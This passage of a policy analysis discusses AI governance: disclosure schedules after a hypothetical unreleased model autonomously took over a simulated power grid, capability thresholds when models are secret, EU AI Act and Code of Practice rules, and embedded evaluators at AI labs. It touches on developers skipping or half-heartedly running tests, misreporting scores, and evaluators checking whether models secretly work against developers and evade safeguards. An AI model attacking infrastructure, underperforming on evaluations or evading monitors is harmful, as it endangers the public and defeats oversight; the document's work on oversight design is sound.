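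| 30 | The public | The result, test conditions, main safeguards and reasons for redactions | The software's name, the flaws and records of attempts |
| 61 | Grid operators | The maker's repair, instructions for installing it and signs of an attack | The full sequence of the attack |

The software's maker learns of the flaws on the first day because repairs take time. If the maker needs 60 days to prepare a repair and operators need another 30 to install it, the operators will finish on day 91, about a month before Lab A releases the model. If the maker learned of the flaws with the public on day 30, the operators would finish on the release date, and any delay would leave some grids unprotected. The maker doesn't need to know which model found the flaws.

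CISA can ask the maker to speed up the repair and can contact operators that don't install it. Lab A includes the California office on day 1 because the next quarterly summary might be three months away. Sending CISA its own copy avoids any doubt about whether the state may forward the report. From January 2027, Lab A should also check which summaries New York and Illinois require. If it operates in the EU, it needs a separate schedule for reporting to the Commission.

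Lab A could send Lab B a message like this: "An unreleased model took over a simulated power grid in 30 of 100 attempts. It had software tools and no human help, its usage filters were off, and nobody was defending the network. We recommend testing any model with similar coding ability under the same conditions." If the institute later finds a mistake in the simulation, Lab A should send a correction to everyone who received the warning.

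The schedule should change if the danger becomes more immediate. If the details leaked on day 20, Lab A and the maker should warn operators the same day, even if no repair is ready, and advise them to disconnect exposed systems or limit remote access. If the model reached a real grid, Lab A should first contact the operator and the relevant emergency authorities, then work out which legal deadlines apply. If the repair were still unfinished on day 120, Lab A should delay the release or show that its filters reliably block the attack.

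## Writing thresholds that work when some capabilities are secret

A regulator that has read Lab A's confidential report knows more than Lab B does, but it has to apply the same published rule to both companies. Suppose it scores models on a scale of dangerous ability. The best public model scores 160, Lab A's secret model scores 170, and Lab B's new model scores 162.

Suppose a rule covers any model that matches or exceeds the most advanced one. Lab B's model, which scores 162, would be covered if it were compared only with public models, the best of which scores 160. It would not be covered if the comparison included Lab A's secret model, which scores 170, even though Lab B's model is equally dangerous in both cases. A rule covering every model that scores 155 or more would apply to both labs, whatever either had kept secret.

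### Four ways to set a threshold

| Design | Who can tell that a model has crossed it | How secrecy distorts it | Does it cover Lab B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed level: a score of 155 or more | The developer, and anyone else who can test the model | The level stays the same, but outsiders cannot see which unreleased models have passed it | Yes |
| Public frontier: at least as capable as the best public model | Anyone who can test both models | The level lags behind what developers can build, then jumps when one of them releases a stronger model | Yes, until Lab A releases its model |
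| True frontier: at least as capable as the best model anywhere | Only someone who can test every developer's models | One hidden model releases all the weaker ones | No |
| Training compute: more than a stated number of operations | The developer, usually before training starts | A secret training method can produce a dangerous model below the limit | Yes, if Lab B used enough computing power |

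METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, includes a fixed threshold for cyberattacks. A model reaches it by solving, with 50% reliability, hacking tasks that would take a median human expert eight hours. Lab B could apply this threshold without knowing anything about Lab A, but it would need enough tasks to measure the success rate accurately. On a 20-task test, a model with a true success rate of 55% would score below 50% about a quarter of the time.

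Secrecy can still lead a regulator to choose the wrong level. The regulator might choose 155 because no public model below that score can attack a grid, while Lab A privately knows that some models scoring 150 can. A fixed level also becomes outdated, as a fixed baseline does, so the regulator should review it on a set date. It could lower the level immediately on confidential evidence, but raise it only on evidence it can publish.

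A threshold tied to the public frontier updates automatically, but it makes Lab B's duties depend on Lab A's release date. The rule covers Lab B's model if Lab B releases it the day before Lab A releases its own, but not if Lab B waits until the day after, because the best public model then scores 170.

Small differences are also hard to measure. Suppose the random error in each score has a standard deviation of 3 points. Lab B's model would score lower than the best public model in about 32% of comparisons, because only 2 points separate them and both scores contain error. It would score below a fixed level of 155 only about 1% of the time.

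The United States briefly had a threshold tied to public models, though it concerned exports. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which restricted exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the most powerful open-weight one. In May 2025 the department announced it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to start complying. Hidden models could not have moved that limit, because it depended on open-weight models, which anyone can download and test. But the release of a single powerful open-weight model would have exempted every weaker closed model.

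The true frontier is the worst basis for an exemption. Lab B could not tell whether the rule covered its model, and neither could Lab A, because a third developer might have a secret model that scores 175. If the rule applied only to released models, Lab B could exempt its own product by training a stronger model and keeping it internal. Knowing the true frontier still helps a regulator decide which dangers to test for and whether the fixed level is too high.

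One advantage of training compute is that a developer can estimate it in advance, without anyone having to know what the model can do. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, then by six. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens would need about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. But if Lab A secretly found a way to get the same ability from a tenth of the compute, its model would need only 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations and would fall below a limit of 10²⁵.

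A compute limit can also cover too many models. The chairs who led the drafting of the safety chapter of the AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) assumed that the chapter would apply to about 5 to 15 providers. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the EU's limit of 10²⁵ operations within a few years, and suggested raising the limit or adding measures based on capability.

A regulator can avoid some of these weaknesses by using compute to decide who must run a test and a fixed score to decide who needs safeguards. If Lab A and Lab B both exceeded the compute limit, both would have to run the grid test. Both would score above 155 and need the safeguards, and neither would have to know the other's result. To catch models that stay under the compute limit because of a secret training method, the regulator could also require the test for any model that scores close to the best public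 model on ordinary benchmarks.

### High-impact capabilities under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act combines a relative definition with a compute threshold. A general-purpose model falls under the Act's strictest duties if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Neither the Act nor the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) specifies whether an unreleased model can be one of "the most advanced".

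The word "recorded" doesn't settle the question, because Lab A's internal log of the grid test is a record in the ordinary sense and the definition does not require a public one. A stronger argument for excluding Lab A's model is that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. That exclusion fits Lab A's model during testing, but is harder to apply once 300 engineers use it for their daily work. The Commission also considers that a model's lifecycle begins with its main pre-training run, and some duties start well before release, so it would be hard to argue that the Act exempts all unreleased models.

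The plural "models" may matter more in practice. The European Commission asks whether a model is "amongst" the most advanced, so Lab B's model does not have to beat the single best one. If the group included models scoring 160, 162 and 170, Lab B's model, at 162, would be covered even if Lab A's model counted. But if Lab A had a secret model at 250, Lab B could argue that 162 was no longer close to the top. The Commission says it expects the required level to change as capabilities increase.

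The compute presumption makes this argument less useful to Lab B. If Lab B's model passes 10²⁵ operations, Lab B may argue that the model is not among the most advanced, but it has to supply the evidence, including actual or forecast benchmark results. The Commission then decides whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question, and Lab B's duties continue in the meantime. Lab B cannot cite a hidden model it doesn't know about. The Commission might know of that model from Lab A, but should not use that knowledge to release Lab B from its duties.

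Lab B also cannot rely on its own safeguards to show that its model poses no systemic risk, because the Commission considers that a model with high-impact capabilities still poses this risk after its developer has added protections. If the Commission did accept Lab B's arguments, Lab B would have to notify it again if the facts changed substantially.

The Commission can designate a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. An alert from the Act's scientific panel can prompt this. Designation could cover a model that Lab A had trained with little compute by a secret method, but only if somebody told the Commission or the panel what the model could do.

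The Commission could remove much of the uncertainty. The Act lets it adjust the thresholds and add benchmarks through delegated acts, which are detailed rules made under the Act. It could add a fixed score on a test of attacks on infrastructure. It could also state in its guidelines that an unreleased model never raises the level that other models must reach, although those guidelines aren't binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

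### What the Code of Practice allows developers to compare

The Code of Practice treats security and safety differently. On security, it exempts a model from the commitment to protect against theft and unauthorised access if the model is less capable than at least one open-weight model. METR's template includes the same exemption.

Lab A's secret model cannot exempt Lab B, because nobody can download it. If the best open-weight model scored 150, Lab B would have to protect its own model, but it would be exempt if somebody published the weights of a model that scored 165. The literal wording would also exempt Lab B if thieves posted Lab A's weights online. The AI Office could explicitly exclude stolen weights, so that a theft from Lab A would not end Lab B's duty to protect its own model.

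The Code has no such exemption on safety, but it lets a developer use lighter procedures for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code's safety chapter came out, or have passed a full risk assessment that the developer reported to the AI Office. The developer must also have enough information about the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the developer's own models, and for any others if the developer has everything needed for a full assessment, including the parameters. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from small increases that do not materially raise the risk.

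Lab B therefore can't use Lab A's model as its reference. But if an earlier Lab B model scored 165 and had passed a full assessment, the new model, which scored 162, might qualify. If it did, Lab B would not have to give outside evaluators free access to the new model after release, update its report every six months or publish a summary. It would still need appropriate safeguards. This part of the Code lets a company cite only a model that it knows well and has reason to think safe, whereas OpenAI's clause on rivals lets a company cite a dangerous competing model as a reason to do less.

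A rival's model could still influence the decision indirectly. The Code suggests that developers study the capabilities of other models on the market when they analyse a risk, and it allows them to use risk estimates alongside capability tiers. A developer could try to argue in this analysis that its release adds little risk, which may be part of why Williams and colleagues found the position on safety unclear. The tiers must be measurable and defined by what the model can do, so they work much like fixed levels.

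But private information can increase a developer's duties. The Code defines a "similar model" by what the developer knows from "public and/or private information". If Lab B heard in confidence that a similar model at Lab A had nearly caused a serious incident, Lab B might have to update the report on its own model. Lab A's successful attack on a simulated grid probably doesn't count as a near miss, but the Code also calls for an update when new developments suggest that an earlier risk assessment was materially inaccurate.

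### Acting on a report that the regulator cannot publish

Suppose Lab B plans to release its model four weeks after the regulator receives Lab A's report. The regulator cannot fairly punish Lab B for crossing a threshold that exists only in a confidential file, but it can use the file to decide what to investigate, and then impose duties that Lab B can read and contest.

The quickest response is a general alert to all frontier developers. It could warn that models with strong coding ability may be able to take over industrial control software without human help, while leaving out Lab A's name, the software and its flaws. In the EU, the AI Office could send the alert directly to the Code's signatories, who would then have to take it into account when identifying risks. An alert fails if it is too vague to change anyone's plans, but a more specific one might help attackers find the flaws. Developers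 who receive alerts every week may also stop reading them.

In *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026), the head of CISA from 2021 to 2025 proposed gathering the information for such warnings at weekly meetings of government security officials and technical leaders from frontier developers. They would examine incidents, near misses and newly discovered capabilities, including intelligence about foreign models, and write a classified assessment of the most plausible dangers. A senior White House official could order more government testing. The article cites an earlier CISA programme in which competing companies shared sensitive information about cyber threats.

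This council might know the true frontier better than any single company. But developers without a seat could not read its assessments, and members might learn how far their competitors had progressed. The regulator would still need to turn the secret assessment into a publicly stated duty.

A required test does this without revealing the reason. The regulator could order every developer above a stated level of compute to run a grid test within three weeks. If 12 developers each spent $500,000, the total would be $6 million. If each developer's model had a 31% chance of having the ability, as Lab B calculated for its own model after hearing about Lab A, the regulator could expect three or four of the 12 models to have it.

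The test might reveal how to carry out the attack, so the regulator may have to supply a simulation that developers cannot inspect. Developers could also train their models on the test, or run it so carelessly that a capable model fails. A developer just below the compute level would not have to run the test.

If the regulator wants Lab B in particular to delay its release, it needs to send the lab a private notice. The notice should state the suspected ability, summarise the evidence, and explain what Lab B must do and how it can object. The Commission's procedure for rejecting a company's arguments about systemic risk is a useful model. Under that procedure, the company receives a draft decision, can respond to it, and can see its file except where that would expose confidential information.

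That exception also makes the notice hard to contest. Lab B might suspect that Lab A's simulated grid was unrealistically easy to attack, but could not prove it without seeing the simulation. The regulator could let an independent expert examine the simulation on Lab B's behalf. Private notices also make it easier for a regulator to favour one company, since outsiders cannot compare how it treats different companies.

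Setting a publication date limits this risk. For Lab A's finding, the regulator could promise to publish its reasons on day 91, when grid operators expect to have finished installing the repair. The Code has a similar default for independent evaluators who study a model after its release. Developers may not block or delay publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days, about six weeks, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, such as when publication would materially increase risk.

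A publication date is useless if the regulator keeps extending it, but publishing while many grids remain exposed is dangerous. One compromise would be to allow a single 30-day extension and require an independent reviewer to approve any more.

### Removing the reward for not looking

When a duty starts only after a developer has found a dangerous capability, the developer can avoid the duty by not testing. The earlier calculation showed that at a 31% chance of the grid ability, Lab B's test was worth its cost, but it left out the cost of acting on a positive result. Suppose the test is completely reliable, and a positive result would require safeguards and delay that cost Lab B $50 million. Testing would then cost Lab B $16 million on average, including the price of the test, and would avert an expected loss of only about $1.2 million. Lab B would be nearly $15 million better off not testing,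 even if an attack would cost the public far more than it would cost Lab B.

Required testing removes that choice if the penalty for skipping a test is large enough. If the regulator catches half of the developers that skip the test, the penalty has to be about $30 million to make skipping unprofitable. Better inspections would allow a smaller penalty.

The requirement should also specify when developers must test. METR's template proposes lighter tests at each doubling of effective compute, which counts better training methods as well as computing power. It also proposes them before the model gets new tools or new teams get access to it. A training run that grew from 10²⁵ to 10²⁷ units of effective compute would pass six doublings, so a developer that skipped the tests would leave obvious gaps in its records.

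A developer could still put little effort into its tests. The Code makes this easier to detect by requiring at least five random samples of a model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. If the samples from Lab B's grid test showed that the model was tested without the hacking tools an attacker would give it, the office could reject the result. The Code also requires a safety margin in case the tests did not bring out a model's full ability.

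Staff may accidentally discover capabilities that the required tests do not cover. An engineer at Lab A might find the grid ability while using the model to repair ordinary software, and managers might hesitate to report it if they expected a penalty. The regulator could promise not to penalize a developer for having trained the model if it reports within seven days of the first convincing result, and to give it 60 days to install safeguards. The developer should lose this protection if it releases the model in the meantime or has hidden earlier results.

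The Code offers some reassurance to people who report. It says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and it lists not retaliating against staff who inform the authorities as one sign of a healthy safety culture. The drafting chairs thought existing law left gaps and asked the AI Office to create an anonymous channel for whistleblowers.

Lawsuits can discourage developers from keeping good records. In November 2026, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that California had sued OpenAI and that the state's attorney general had called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". A developer that recorded fewer incidents might have given the state less to cite. California may be right to sue, but penalties should be heavier for a company that fails to record an incident than for one that records and reports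 it promptly.

### Checking claims about secret models

A developer may also run the right test but misreport the result, and the threshold's design affects which lie would benefit it. If the threshold is fixed at 155, a developer whose model scores 156 gains by reporting 154. If the threshold is tied to the public frontier, overstating a public model's score as 165 would release Lab B. If secret models also counted, Lab A could release Lab B just by claiming to have a model at 170, and no customer could check the claim.

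Outside testing is the obvious remedy. Companies have sometimes evaluated models together, as Williams and colleagues note, but a competitor would make a poor permanent inspector because it could profit from what it sees. In September 2026 Anthropic therefore committed to embedded evaluators, staff of outside organisations who have access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

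Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team had started to receive this access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms for each evaluator. OpenAI named four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The description of their work below comes mainly from ITPro, and the length of one pilot comes from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

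| Company and evaluator | What the evaluator examines | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six staff with office space, company hardware and internal systems; may publish without approval, subject to narrow redactions |
| Anthropic: SecureBio | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report | Narrow access; needs approval to publish |
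| Anthropic: Faculty, part of Accenture | Planned work includes model evaluations and adversarial testing | Early stage, with more limited access than METR |
| OpenAI: Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Access to selected models, including some unreleased ones, and to training data and records of flagged behaviour |
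| OpenAI: Goodfire | Models during training runs | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will publish findings |
| OpenAI: METR | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on the largest reinforcement-learning run | Two separate assessments |
| OpenAI: Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Six-week pilot on site |

METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes closest to what the companies promised. Reuters reported that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, and that METR may publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted content. But customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Experts also worry about the companies choosing their own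 evaluators.

OpenAI's programme is narrower. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If Apollo hears from an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

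In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of organisations and their planned work, but concluded that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge of employee-level access. He thought it might satisfy OpenAI's weaker commitment under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September. Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

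Anthropic describes the accord's pledge as one to partner with independent external "auditors or evaluators", and OpenAI says its four assessors support its own commitment, so the accord's auditor is not a single national inspector. To put the auditor in place, these two companies have so far chosen evaluators and started limited assessments. Neither programme covers the other four signatories (Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI) or any developer that did not sign.

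METR is the only named evaluator that works inside both OpenAI and Anthropic. It might therefore be the first outsider to notice that one company had a hidden model like Lab A's while the other was preparing a release like Lab B's. But its work at OpenAI focuses on alignment and monitoring, so it may not produce capability scores comparable with Anthropic's. A regulator could ask METR to run the same grid test at both companies and report only whether each model had reached 155. The regulator would then know which safeguards to require, and neither company would see the other's score.
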